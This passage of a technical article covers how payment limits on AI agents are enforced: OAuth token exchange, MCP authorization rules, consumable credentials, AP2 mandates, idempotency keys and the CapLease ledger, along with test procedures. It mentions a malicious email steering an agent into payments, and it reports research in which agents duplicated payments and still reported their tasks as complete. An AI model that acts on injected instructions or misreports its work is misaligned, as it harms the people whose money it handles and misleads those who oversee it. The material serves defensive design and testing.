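The software will still sign whatever payment the model proposes, including one prompted by a malicious email. Refusing repeated proofs doesn't create a budget either, because the software can sign a new proof for every payment.

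### Getting a separate token for a sub-agent

The easiest way for a coordinating agent to delegate ten invoices is to share its token with the sub-agent. The sub-agent then has all of the coordinating agent's access, and the payment service can't tell the two apart.

With token exchange (RFC 8693), the coordinating agent sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a new one, perhaps with a narrower scope or for a single service. The new token can name the manager as the person whose authority it uses and the sub-agent as the current actor, so the payment log can show both. If the sub-agent delegates again, the token can also list earlier actors, but services must base access decisions on the current actor and treat the earlier ones only as a record.

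Token exchange doesn't guarantee a narrower token, since that depends on the authorization server's policy. It also doesn't divide a usage limit among the new tokens. Exchanging a token marked "40 payments" four times could produce four tokens with the same mark, so a builder who splits work among sub-agents has to divide the 40 payments some other way.

### Tool connections under MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. The latest version is dated 28 July 2026. The announcement of its release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026), described it as the largest revision since launch and said it would align more closely with ordinary OAuth.

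Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional. Its rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web. A server that runs as a local program and exchanges text directly with the agent's software should instead take its credentials from its environment. Those credentials can include a long-lived API key that has none of the protections described below.

For web servers, the most useful rule limits each token to its intended audience. The agent's software must name the MCP server when it requests a token, and the server must refuse tokens meant for anyone else. Without this check, a malicious calendar tool could make payments with the token an agent sent it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it receives. To call another service, the server must use a separate token.

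Some authorization servers, however, don't support naming an audience. The agent's software must send the name anyway, but the authorization server may ignore it. The MCP server must then confirm in another way that the token is meant for it, or refuse the request.

The rules on token lifetime are looser. Authorization servers "should" issue short-lived tokens, with no stated maximum. They decide whether to issue refresh tokens, and must rotate those they give to software that can't store a secret securely, such as an app on a user's computer. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that OAuth deployments were often designed for short interactions, while agents may work for long periods and need more permissions along the way.

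The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses step-up authorization when an agent needs a permission it lacks. If an agent can read files but tries to write one, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The agent's software should then request a token that covers the new scope and everything it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but it can also leave the agent with write access for hours after a single write. MCP allows other ways of handling the refusal, and for a rare, risky action it would be better to get a separate short-lived token and discard it afterwards.

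The core MCP specification uses bearer tokens, has no use count, and doesn't list DPoP, token exchange or RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on. The July revision removed protocol-level sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes), so an agent's consecutive requests can easily reach different machines. To enforce a limit of 40 payments, an MCP server therefore has to keep the count somewhere all its machines can access.

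MCP relies on a draft, citing version 13 of OAuth 2.1. An earlier version, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2024), was intended to replace OAuth 2.0 and its separate bearer-token standard.

### Transaction tokens and the agent drafts

After a payment request reaches a company, it may pass through several internal programs, such as a fraud check and an accounting system. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token for this stage. The program that receives the request exchanges the agent's access token for a transaction token, and the internal programs use that same token to authorize their calls to each other.

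A sample token describes an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. A compromised internal program can't change the order to 1,000 shares without invalidating the token's signature. The token works only within the company's group of systems, so the agent still needs an ordinary access token to reach them.

The proposal allows a transaction token to outlast the access token that the company exchanged for it, so revocation can take longer to have full effect. Suppose the company checks tokens offline, and the manager revokes a five-minute access token just after the server issues it. The company could still exchange that token for a six-minute transaction token just before it expires, and some internal actions could continue for 11 minutes after the revocation.

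Each transaction token has a unique identifier, which a service could record to detect reuse. The standard fields don't include a use count. A company could add one, but programs must ignore fields they don't support, so any that don't support the count would accept the token anyway. An authorization server, by contrast, would reject an unknown field in an RFC 9396 request.

Version 11 of the Tulshibagwale and colleagues draft, dated 30 July 2026, is a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. According to the IETF's status page in early September, the draft had working-group consensus and was waiting for a write-up. The group aimed to submit it for final review in December.

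The drafts specifically about agents are at a much earlier stage. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual proposal from May, would identify the agent in a transaction token with the existing field for the current actor. An April version of the same proposal (IETF, 2026) instead defined new fields for the agent and for the person or system that started its work. A builder who had adopted the April fields would have needed to change them a month later.

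Raut (2026) also published a draft of best practices for transaction tokens in July. Anyone can submit an individual Internet-Draft, and the IETF doesn't endorse a draft by publishing it on its site. Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, and the May proposal is due to expire on 23 November. These drafts are useful for ideas, but a company shouldn't treat them as settled standards when it buys or builds a product.

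### Testing a deployment

Four tests can show whether the limits work. They should use a harmless operation, such as checking a payment's status. Requests should go directly to the service, because the agent's usual software may refresh its token after a refusal and try again, which would hide the result.

A tester can check that a service enforces expiry by saving an access token, confirming that it works, and trying it again just after it expires. An MCP server must then return error code 401. If the token still works, the tester can keep trying until it fails and compare the extra time with the margin that the service allows for inaccurate clocks. If the service runs on more than one machine, the tester should repeat the test on several of them.

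To test token refresh, a tester leaves the agent's software running unattended and records when the authorization server refuses to issue another access token. If the server is still issuing them the next morning, the five-minute access-token lifetime is not limiting the agent's access. The tester then requests a broader scope during a refresh, which the server must refuse. If the server rotates refresh tokens, the tester also tries an old one and checks that someone receives an alert.

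A tester can measure revocation delay by sending one request a second, revoking the grant, and recording when the last request succeeds. The test should start with a newly issued token, because one with ten seconds left will soon expire anyway and make revocation look almost instant under an offline check. The agent's software should keep trying to refresh during the test, in case the revocation cancelled only the access token. If the system uses transaction tokens, the tester should also record when the last internal action succeeds.

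A wrong-audience test presents a valid token for the calendar service to the payment service. The token should come from the same authorization server that issues the payment service's tokens and have a scope that would allow the operation, so that the audience is the only reason to refuse it. A made-up token isn't enough, because the service could reject its signature without checking the audience. If an MCP server calls other services, the tester should also inspect an outgoing request to make sure it doesn't contain the token that the agent sent.

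## Issuing a permit that is used up

The number in a signed permit doesn't change when the agent uses it, so enforcing a limit of 40 payments requires a ledger kept by someone other than the agent. Issuing a new permit marked "39" after the first payment wouldn't remove that need, because the agent could keep a copy of the old permit and present it again.

Most of the work in building a consumable permit is deciding who records each use in the ledger and when.

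### A logic in which premises run out

In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (2007), Bowers, Bauer and colleagues worked out how to issue permits that are used up, for a system that opens office doors by smartphone. To open a door, a person's phone sends the door's computer a formal proof, built from signed credentials, that the door owner's policy allows it. Such proofs suit chains of delegation, where one body vouches for a bank and the bank vouches for a customer, but not anything in limited supply, because in ordinary logic a premise stays true however often someone uses it. For example, a client of a computing service could use the same payment to run job after job.

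The group turned to linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In linear logic, using a premise uses it up. Suppose someone has $10, and a book and a cinema ticket cost $10 each. In ordinary logic, they can conclude that they can buy the book, that they can buy the ticket, and therefore that they can buy both. In linear logic, buying the book uses up the premise "I have $10", so they can't also buy the ticket.

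The notation keeps reusable and consumable premises in separate lists:

Γ; Δ ⊢ F

This means that someone can obtain one copy of F by using every premise in Δ exactly once and those in Γ any number of times. A lasting credential, such as a bank's accreditation, goes in Γ, and a permit to open a door once goes in Δ. A program that checks proofs can then reject one that spends the same $10 twice or leaves a premise in Δ unused. A related system called affine logic would allow unused premises, but Bowers and colleagues wanted to prevent consumable credentials from silently disappearing during the reasoning.

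The checker examines one proof at a time, though, so the logic alone can't stop someone from using the same credential in a second proof at another door. Each consumable credential therefore names a ratifier, a server that records the credential's uses and refuses any beyond the limit.

### Opening a door once

In one of the group's examples, Alice is out of town and her student Bob needs to borrow a book from her office. She wants to let him in once.

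1. Alice signs a credential that lets Bob open her office and names the ratifier.
2. Bob asks the door to open. The door's computer replies with the statement he must prove, which includes a nonce, a value it generates for this request only.
3. Bob's phone signs his request and combines it with Alice's credential to form a proof.
4. The phone sends the proof to the ratifier. If Bob hasn't used the credential before, the ratifier records the use and signs a confirmation that identifies the credential, the proof and the statement with its nonce.
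5. The door's computer checks the signatures, the confirmation and the proof, and opens the door.

Bob can copy the confirmation as easily as the permit, but the copy won't open anything else. Another door would send a different nonce, which the confirmation wouldn't match. If the ratifier confirmed only the credential, Bob could keep both files and reuse them without contacting the ratifier.

A ratifier can also track an amount. In a shopping example, Alice's bank runs the ratifier, which deducts $100 from her account before confirming her proof of payment. The bank records the nonce so that the shop can't cash the same proof twice. For the invoices, the ledger could likewise confirm one payment of $640 for invoice 17 and deduct it from the $12,000.

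### The moment of use

The ratifier spends Bob's credential after his phone finishes the proof but before the door checks it. Bowers and colleagues considered spending it earlier or later and rejected both options.

If the phone used up credentials while building the proof, it could exhaust everything Bob holds without opening a door, because it tries many combinations of credentials and most of them fail. Likewise, when an agent considers several ways to do a task, only the one it carries out should count against its permits.

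If a credential were spent when the door checked the proof, nobody could tell whether the proof was valid by examining it, because its validity would depend on who had checked what beforehand. The attached confirmation puts evidence in the proof that the credential was available.

The group set two conditions for the ratifiers. The first, Bounded Use, covers the whole system rather than one proof. If a credential δ allows #δ uses, and the completed proofs have lists of consumable premises Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, then δ may appear at most #δ times across all the lists.

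The second, Atomicity, matters when a request needs several consumable credentials. Either the ratifiers record all of the uses and the proof succeeds, or they record none. For example, a student registering for a class that meets three mornings a week needs three free time slots, a seat in the class and enough unused credit hours, which three different ratifiers manage. Without atomicity, the seat ratifier could refuse after the calendar ratifier had recorded its part, and her three time slots would be used up even though she wasn't enrolled.

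To prevent this, the ratifiers run a contract-signing protocol, an exchange of messages after which either every honest party has a fully signed contract or nobody does. A trusted third party settles disputes by completing or cancelling the contract. Bowers and colleagues warn against giving this role to the requester, who could misbehave and gain unlimited uses. An agent's own software shouldn't coordinate its ledgers for the same reason.

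Atomicity doesn't guarantee that the door opens. If the lock jams after the ratifier has recorded the use, someone has to restore the credential by other means. The service can make such failures rarer by issuing a consumable promise that the resource is available, which the requester must include in the proof.

### What the records cost

For n ratifiers to agree, the prototype's protocol needs on the order of n³ messages in n² rounds, so going from two ratifiers to four takes roughly eight times as many messages. Each message also carries a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its contents are correct without revealing the secrets behind them.

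Bowers and colleagues measured the delay with two to five ratifiers, each on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 computer. They plot the results on a scale that ends at 2,000 milliseconds but don't give the individual values. Each ratifier took about 95 milliseconds to check a proof with ten credentials, including the signatures, so the agreement protocol caused most of the delay. The researchers expected a typical request to need no more than two consumable credentials. The invoice permit needs only one ledger, so it doesn't need contract signing.

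A later file system from the same university uses a central database instead. Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning, in *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, considered distributed ratifiers slow in practice and unnecessary for a centralized system. Before allowing access to a file, their software checks every other condition and then does the following:

1. It starts an exclusive database transaction, which makes other requests wait.
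2. It confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates.
3. It confirms that the use-once certificates exist and that nobody has used them.
4. It marks them as used and commits the change.
5. It grants access.

If the certificates are marked before access is granted, a crash between the two steps can waste one. Granting access first could allow an access that the database never recorded. Morgenstern and colleagues preferred the first risk because an administrator can use the access logs to find a wasted certificate and restore it.

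Reading a file's details took 2.6 milliseconds without a use-once certificate and 156 milliseconds with one. Each additional certificate added about a millisecond. Checking one ordinary certificate for revocation brought the time to 3.1 milliseconds, because that check reads the database without changing it. Almost all of the extra time therefore comes from writing to the database.

An extra 156 milliseconds per invoice adds about six seconds to a 20-minute job with 40 invoices. A busier system could have trouble, because if most of that time falls inside the exclusive transaction, the database can handle only about six uses a second across all users. The tests ran on a 7,200 rpm hard disk, so current storage should be faster, but every counted use still needs a durable write.

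A system can count uses at the enforcement point without linear logic. Morgenstern and colleagues mention Nexus, an earlier system that did this but treated use-once credentials like any others when building proofs, so a user could build a proof that seemed correct and then have it refused. Most builders of payment agents won't need formal proofs, but the agent's planning software should still account for how much of the budget remains.

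### Where to keep the count

An agent may call several services that different companies run, so the builder has to choose who keeps the count.

| Who keeps the count | Delay for each use | Effect of an outage | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A network request and a database write | No service can accept the permit | The issuer sees uses at every service |
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | A database write at the gateway | All tools behind the gateway stop | The gateway's operator sees requests to every tool |
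| Target service | A database write at the service | Only that service stops | Each service sees only its own uses |
| Secure hardware beside the agent | A local write and a signature | Losing the device loses the remaining uses | No outside party needs a full history |

The target service, here the payment service, is the best place to keep the invoice count. It can record the use in the same database transaction as the payment, and the agent can't reach the money by another route. The service already has the payee and the amount, so keeping the count there reveals nothing new.

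This doesn't work for a budget that covers several services. If the agent could pay through two banks that don't share records, each might allow the full $12,000. The issuer or a gateway could keep one total for both, but the banks would then have to refuse any payment that the issuer or gateway hadn't approved. Otherwise the agent could bypass the shared limit.

An outside ledger may receive more information than it needs. The ratifiers in Bowers and colleagues' design receive the entire proof, the statement and the credentials. A ratifier can use these to decide whether to approve a request, but they also show the bank's ratifier which shop Alice is paying. For a simple budget, a ledger could work with only a permit number, an amount and a code that identifies the request.

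Secure hardware can keep the count offline. The device holds a signing key and a counter that nobody can turn back, and it stops after signing 40 requests. An ordinary file on the agent's computer wouldn't be enough, because someone could reset the count by restoring a backup from before the first payment. The payment service still has to reject repeated signatures, and an agent that runs on two machines needs a way to divide the uses between two devices.

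The builder also has to decide whether an enforcement point that can't reach the ledger should refuse a request or accept it without knowing whether any budget remains. Refusal seems the right default for payments and deletions. A second copy of the ledger doesn't remove the choice, since two copies that lose contact could both approve the fortieth payment.

### Preventing a second use or finding it later

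Designers of electronic cash faced the same problem, since anyone can copy a digital coin. The simplest solution is for the shop to ask the bank whether a customer has already spent the coin. This prevents double spending, but the shop can't accept coins when the bank is offline.

Some offline schemes let the shop accept the coin at once and have the bank look for duplicates later. The coin contains the customer's identity, split into pieces, and each payment reveals a random selection of them. The pieces from one payment reveal nothing useful, but those from two payments with the same coin are almost certainly enough to identify the customer. The bank can then recover the money or call the police.

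Bowers and colleagues note that detecting double spending doesn't require an online server, but that detection isn't enough for access control in general. For example, finding out that someone opened a door twice doesn't undo the second visit.

For agents, detection is reasonable when the action is easy to reverse and someone will pay for the damage. A company might accept it for internal computing charges that it settles each night, but it is a poor choice for customer emails or deleted records. The threat of punishment is also a weak deterrent here, because tracing a double payment to the finance agent only identifies the manager's own software. The coin contains no information about an attacker who steered the agent with an email.

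### Macaroons and counted access to web services

A macaroon is a bearer credential that its holder can narrow by adding conditions called caveats. A service might issue one for uploading files to Alice's folder. Alice could add "only to album 123" and pass it to a friend, who could add "only until noon". A chain of keyed hashes, short codes that only someone with the right secret can produce, keeps later holders from removing these conditions.

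Someone could also add the caveat "at most 40 payments". The service can check most caveats by comparing them with the request, the clock and the item the agent wants to use. But a count depends on earlier requests, so the service needs a ledger. Payments made with any copy of the macaroon must count towards the same limit, including copies with further caveats. The service should refuse a macaroon with a caveat it doesn't recognise, just as it should refuse a detailed OAuth request with unknown fields.

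Cao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, point out that OAuth, its detailed requests and macaroons all rely on checks that don't use the history of earlier actions. They add this history to OAuth. An app's developer registers two small programs with the service, one to decide whether to allow a request and one to update the history after a request succeeds. The service runs both in a sandbox.

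Use-counted permits allow policies such as "read each email at most once". A trip-planning app needs to read each booking email only once, so under this policy a thief who steals its token can't read messages the app has already processed. Another policy allows only one update to a software test result, which prevents an attacker from later changing "failure" to "success".

The app stores the history, but this doesn't break the rule that an agent can't keep its own count, because the service keeps a 256-bit code computed from the latest version. The app must send the history with each request. The service recomputes the code from that history and compares it with the stored code, and the two won't match if the history is altered or outdated. Cao and colleagues chose this arrangement because app developers decide what the history contains, and operators of a large service don't want to store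 unlimited data for millions of users.

The service therefore still has to keep the code, and two requests that arrive together could both pass if the service checks both before updating the code. A service that uses this design for permits should handle requests for the same item one at a time.

The service stores the code under the app, user and item rather than the token, so the history still applies when the token is replaced. This prevents one way of getting fresh permits from an old approval, though the problem returns with retries. The service also counts each item separately. This suits a rule like "Pay each invoice at most once", but a limit of 40 payments in total would need one record for the whole batch.

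In a test with a copy of Google Calendar's interface, the extra checks slowed requests involving one item by 4.3% and those involving ten by 9.5%. Requests with 50 items took 2.2 times as long, partly because the app had to send more history. Cao and colleagues also tried the design with a note-taking app and a trip planner. They put a proxy in front of the note-taking app's storage service because they couldn't change the service. A company could do the same for an agent, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the service.

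The design protects users from stolen tokens, but it assumes that the app's developer is honest and has written the right policy. An agent that can rewrite its own policy programs would have no real limit, so it must not have access to the developer's registration account.

### Payment credentials for agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these limits to shopping. The user signs an open mandate that sets conditions for purchases the agent may make while the user is away. When the agent finds something that qualifies, its software signs a closed mandate for that one purchase. The credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details, checks both mandates before releasing the details, and the merchant makes a similar check on the goods.

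AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines fields for every limit in the manager's permit.

| Limit | AP2 field | Needs a record of earlier payments? |
|---|---|---|
| $900 for each payment | Amount range | No |
| Suppliers on file | Allowed payees | No |
| One hour | Expiry | No |
| 40 payments | Maximum occurrences | Yes |
| $12,000 in total | Budget | Yes |

The credential provider has to check every condition, so it needs to keep a running total of what the agent has spent under the mandate. The card network needs to do the same if it also checks the mandate. For each new payment, a checker adds the amount to its total and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the budget. If it approves the payment, it saves the new total. If a mandate allowed payment methods from two providers that didn't share totals, each could approve $12,000.

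The fields leave some room for mistakes. AP2 specifies the amount range in cents, but the budget field doesn't name a unit, and its example of "1000.00" looks like dollars. A developer who enters $12,000 as 1,200,000 cents could authorize $1.2 million. The rule for maximum occurrences is also ambiguous. It allows a payment if the limit is greater than or equal to "the current occurrences", so with a limit of 40, a checker that counts only earlier payments would accept a forty-first.

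One sample mandate covers a $199 pair of sneakers. It is limited to one merchant, a maximum of $200 and one hour, but it sets no total budget or maximum number of payments. It is safe only if someone prevents the agent from using it twice.

The protocol is weaker here than its list of limits suggests. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one failed. Read literally, this rule would also block the second of 40 permitted payments, because a successful payment doesn't produce a rejection. AP2's security guidance treats every language model as a potential attacker, yet it makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the model, responsible for not signing overlapping purchases. A malicious email can influence that model. The wording may be a mistake, but the guidance says only that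 credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject the overlapping purchases.

A company that uses AP2 should require that rejection in its contract with the provider. It can ask the same questions of Stripe, Visa, Mastercard or any other company that offers payment credentials for agents. The most revealing question is which computer would refuse the forty-first payment, and what record it would use to do so.

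### Testing two copies at once

A permit with one use left should work only once, even if two copies arrive at the same moment. The tester creates such a permit for a harmless operation, such as a one-cent payment between test accounts, and prepares a request with each copy. The requests should go to different enforcement points, for example two machines running the payment service. If the permit works only with the holder's key, the tester signs both requests with that key, as a compromised agent could.

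The requests need different invoice numbers and identifiers. Otherwise the service might refuse the second as a repeat of the first, which would not test the count. The tester sends them simultaneously, then checks that exactly one payment went through. This means checking the accounts as well as the replies, because a service can report a refusal after the money has moved.

One correct result proves little, since the fault may appear only when the requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. The tester should repeat the test with a fresh permit each time and vary the timing slightly. If double payments happened in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts would reveal at least one about 95% of the time. Even a long run of correct results can't prove the fault is absent, so the tester should also confirm that the ledger checks and records a use in one indivisible step.

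A permit that limits an amount needs its own version of the test. With $10 left in the budget, the tester sends two requests for $6 at the same time, and only one should succeed. A service that counts payments correctly can still fail if it checks both requests against the $10 before subtracting either payment.

Finally, the tester disconnects one enforcement point from the ledger and sends it a copy of a used-up permit. If the enforcement point accepts the copy, the use limit works only while the enforcement point can reach the ledger.

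## Handling retries, crashes and repeated requests

A permit can pass every test for double use and still let an agent pay twice, because the second payment may come from a second permit. Xu and colleagues give the example of a $500 transfer that a user approves once:

1. The issuer creates a single-use permit for the transfer.
2. The payment service accepts the permit, marks it as used and moves the $500.
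3. The service's reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout.
4. The agent asks to make the transfer again.
5. The issuer still has the user's approval on file but no record that the transfer has used it up, so it creates a second permit.
6. The payment service has never seen this permit before and moves another $500.

Xu and colleagues use the term "semantic replay" for carrying out one authorization more often than allowed, through freshly issued credentials. It can happen even when nobody copies or steals anything and each permit works exactly once. An ordinary network fault can cause it, and so can an attacker who gets the agent to repeat a request.

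### Why checking first can fail

One remedy is to check whether the first payment went through before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested software that makes this check when a failure leaves the outcome unclear. The software substantially reduced duplicates, and the agents still completed most of their tasks.

The check works if the first request has already succeeded or failed, but not if it is still on its way. Suppose the agent looks at the account 30 seconds after a timeout and finds no payment. The request may have been lost, or it may be in a queue and arrive a minute later, and the agent can't tell which. If it sends the payment again, it risks paying twice, and if it doesn't, the supplier may never be paid.

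Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking cannot remove this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose an agent always completes a lost payment within a time T, and a finished payment takes a time λ to appear in the account. If the first request arrives more than T + λ after the timeout, the agent will already have sent the second one. Waiting out the longest possible delay would solve this, but few services publish that limit.

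Li used 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models to measure how often agents duplicate an action. When told to do everything exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs where only the reply was lost and 56% of runs where the first request was still on its way. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent received a normal confirmation and had no reason to suspect a problem.

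Better models help with delayed requests but don't solve the problem. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) quote Li's figures for two OpenAI models, 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agents still reported that the task was complete, so the manager should check the payment service's records instead of the agent's summary.

### Idempotency keys

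An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The agent's software creates one key for invoice 17 and sends it with every attempt to pay that invoice. The service stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again. This also works when the first request is delayed and arrives after the retry, because both requests have the same key.

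Offering keys was enough to reduce duplicates in Li's simulation from 28% to 4%, because agents used them in 98% of runs. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it retried. Software that attached the keys automatically raised the share of runs with every action done exactly once to 99%. Automatic retries that the agent couldn't see cut that share from 72% to 50%. Many network libraries retry by default, so a builder should turn off those retries for any action that has no key.

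Liu and colleagues provide another reason not to let a model choose the key. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out action, its valid key and, in some prompts, a second, invalid key. Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was described as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was described as an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test covered only four tasks, but ordinary software can store a key so easily that there is little reason to leave the choice to a model.

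Services also don't keep keys forever, and the rules in the Liu experiment specified 24 hours. If the reply to a payment request is lost on Friday evening and the agent retries on Monday, a service with that rule treats the payment as new. After the key expires, Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. An account search that finds no payment does not prove this.

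### How CapLease remembers an approval

An idempotency key handles repeats of one request. It doesn't help if the agent gets a second permit and sends it with a new key. CapLease, which Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, prevents this by recording the approval itself. It identifies each authorization, α, by three things:

α = (σ, e, b)

The action, σ, consists of the user, the operation, all of its details and the account or other resource it affects. The confirmation event, e, is the specific occasion when the user approved the action. The budget, b, is the number of times the action may happen, which is 1 for the $500 transfer.

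The ledger allows only one record for each combination of σ and e. When the agent asks again after the timeout, the issuer returns the existing record without adding any budget. A request from a new session or another worker gets the same record, because neither is part of the authorization's identity. If the user wants to send a second $500, she approves it separately, which creates a new confirmation event.

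The approval screen therefore has to create only one confirmation event per decision. If a double click or a page reload creates a second event, the ledger will count one decision as two.

Each permitted use moves through three states:

- **Issued:** the ledger has recorded the permitted use, but nobody has started it.
- **Prepared:** one executor, the program that calls the payment service, has claimed the use.
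- **Committed:** the payment service has returned a receipt, and the ledger has recorded it.

The database checks that the use is still Issued and changes it to Prepared in one atomic operation, so if eight executors try at once, only one succeeds. This step also creates the idempotency key by hashing the record's number, the use's number and the tool's name, so every later attempt has the same key, even on another machine.

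The ledger records the use before the action happens, as with the ratifiers that control office doors. CapLease also tracks uses that have started but not finished, so the software can resume them after a crash.

### What the ledger can and cannot guarantee

Xu and colleagues state the guarantees as three bounds:

N_issue ≤ b

N_admit ≤ b

N_effect ≤ b

N_issue is the number of uses the issuer makes available, N_admit is the number that executors may start, and N_effect is the number of times the action happens. The first bound holds because the ledger has only one record for each approval, and the second holds because of the atomic step.

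The third bound also depends on the payment service. The ledger and the service usually belong to different companies and can't update their records in a single transaction, so a crash can happen between the payment and the ledger's record of it. The table shows the possible results for a permit with one use.

| When the executor crashes | State in the ledger | Result after recovery if the service honours the key | Result if it ignores the key |
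|---|---|---|---|
| Before claiming the use | Issued | One payment | One payment |
| After claiming it, before sending the request | Prepared | One payment | One payment |
| After the payment, before recording the receipt | Prepared | One payment | Two payments |
| After recording the receipt | Committed | One payment | One payment |

The ledger state is Prepared in both the second and third rows, so recovery has to send the request again in case the first one never left. If the service ignores the key, resending in the third row's case produces two payments from a single admitted use, and each further crash could add another. Xu and colleagues confirmed that duplicates occur with a service of this kind. With such a service, it is safer to stop after a crash and have a person check the account.

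### How often agents ask again

To see how often agents repeat a request, Xu and colleagues took 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, and made the result of each uncertain in four ways. They ran every combination with three model families and three random seeds, for 10,152 runs. In 4,036 of these (39.8%), the agent proposed an action equivalent to the first.

| What went wrong | Runs with an equivalent repeat |
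|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The problem affected models from more than one company, with rates of 36% to 44% across the three families. An issuer that tracked only individual permits granted a new one for every repeated request.

But the researchers caused an uncertain outcome in every run, so 39.8% doesn't measure how often agents repeat payments in normal use. If a real service lost one reply in 1,000 and agents reacted as they did here, they would send about six repeat requests per 10,000 payments. The average also gives the four faults equal weight, though they wouldn't be equally common in a real network.

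The 58% after lost acknowledgements and Li's 0.5% measure different things. Xu and colleagues counted repeat requests, while Li counted duplicate actions. Li's figure is also for the strongest models after an explicit instruction to act exactly once, and those models avoided most duplicates by checking before they retried.

### Comparing CapLease with other controls

Xu and colleagues then tested several controls on 282 workflows that contained four kinds of fault. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are published systems that check an agent's authority to take an action. "Authority check only" and "use tracking only" are the two halves of the researchers' own system. The table shows how often each fault got past each control.

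| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed details | Second permit for one approval | Same permit used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use tracking only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
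| Server ledger with authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The authority checks do badly in the last two columns because they weren't designed to count uses, so a second $500 transfer to the right supplier passes just as the first did. Use tracking limits how many times an action can happen, but it doesn't check whether the action should be allowed.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an agent to use a password or key without holding it. The agent proposes an exact operation, the user signs an approval on her own device, and a separate program called the custodian carries out the operation with the secret. The signature covers the operation, a one-time value and the number of uses allowed. It can also cover a list of operations, so the manager could approve 40 exact payments with one signature.

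In the Xu comparison, SUDP blocked a second use of the same approval but issued a fresh one whenever the agent repeated its request, all under a single confirmation from the user. This seems an unfair test of the protocol that Yu and colleagues describe, which requires a new signature for each approval. If a reply were lost, the user would see a second request on her device, and the agent couldn't repeat the $500 transfer unless she signed again. She might well sign, thinking the first attempt had failed. Yu and colleagues also let another agent sign, and if that agent signed automatically, nobody would notice the repeat.

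CapLease is best compared with the server ledger, which keeps the same records and moves them through the same states. The only difference is that CapLease gives the executor a signed copy of the terms, while the server ledger gives it a reference to the record. Both prevented every failure in tests of fresh permits, simultaneous use, crashes, delegation and revocation. The protection therefore comes from the durable record, and the permit's format adds nothing to it. A company with one payment service can get the same protection from a database table that allows one row per approved payment, provided it uses the same atomic updates. A signed copy is more useful when several programs need to read the terms.

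Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted the software in 12,000 crash schedules covering twelve points of failure. When the payment service honoured keys, no used-up approval became usable again and no action happened twice. In another 7,896 tests, with budgets of one, two, five and ten uses, the system never exceeded a budget and still let legitimate requests use every budget in full.

These results assume that the ledger never loses a record it has saved, as it could if someone restored an old backup.

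Recording the three states took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95% of cases took no more than 1.41 milliseconds. For 40 invoices, that adds up to less than a twentieth of a second. With eight workers, the prototype handled 4,650 operations a second.

### Recognising the same action in different words

The ledger can block a repeated action only if it can match the repeat to the original. An agent might propose a transfer of "$500" to "Acme Ltd", then propose the same transfer again as "500.00 USD" to supplier number 2207. If the ledger compares the text of the two calls, it will treat the second as a new action.

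CapLease uses rules for each tool to convert a call into a standard form before comparing it. For payments, the rules might turn every amount into cents and every supplier name into an account number. CapLease rejects ambiguous calls.

Xu and colleagues tested the rules on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. The number of equivalent pairs that went unrecognized fell from 45 (13.9%) to three (0.9%). The rules never treated calls with different effects as the same, but with only 324 such pairs tested, the true rate of this error could still be close to 1%.

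If the ledger fails to match a repeated request to the original, the company may pay an invoice twice. If it wrongly matches two separate requests, a supplier who sent two genuine invoices for $500 may receive only one payment. Including the invoice number in the action's details prevents the second error, but the number has to come from the manager's list, because an agent that could make up invoice numbers could make a repeated request look new.

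The rules depend on an accurate description of each tool, and a mislabelled tool can defeat them.

### Explaining a refusal

If an agent learns only that the service refused its request, it may keep trying or give up on the remaining invoices. Xu and colleagues compared kinds of refusal on 100 tasks that included an attack. The agents safely completed nine tasks at first, 37 when the refusal included a structured reason, and 55 when the software also used that reason to guide a new plan.

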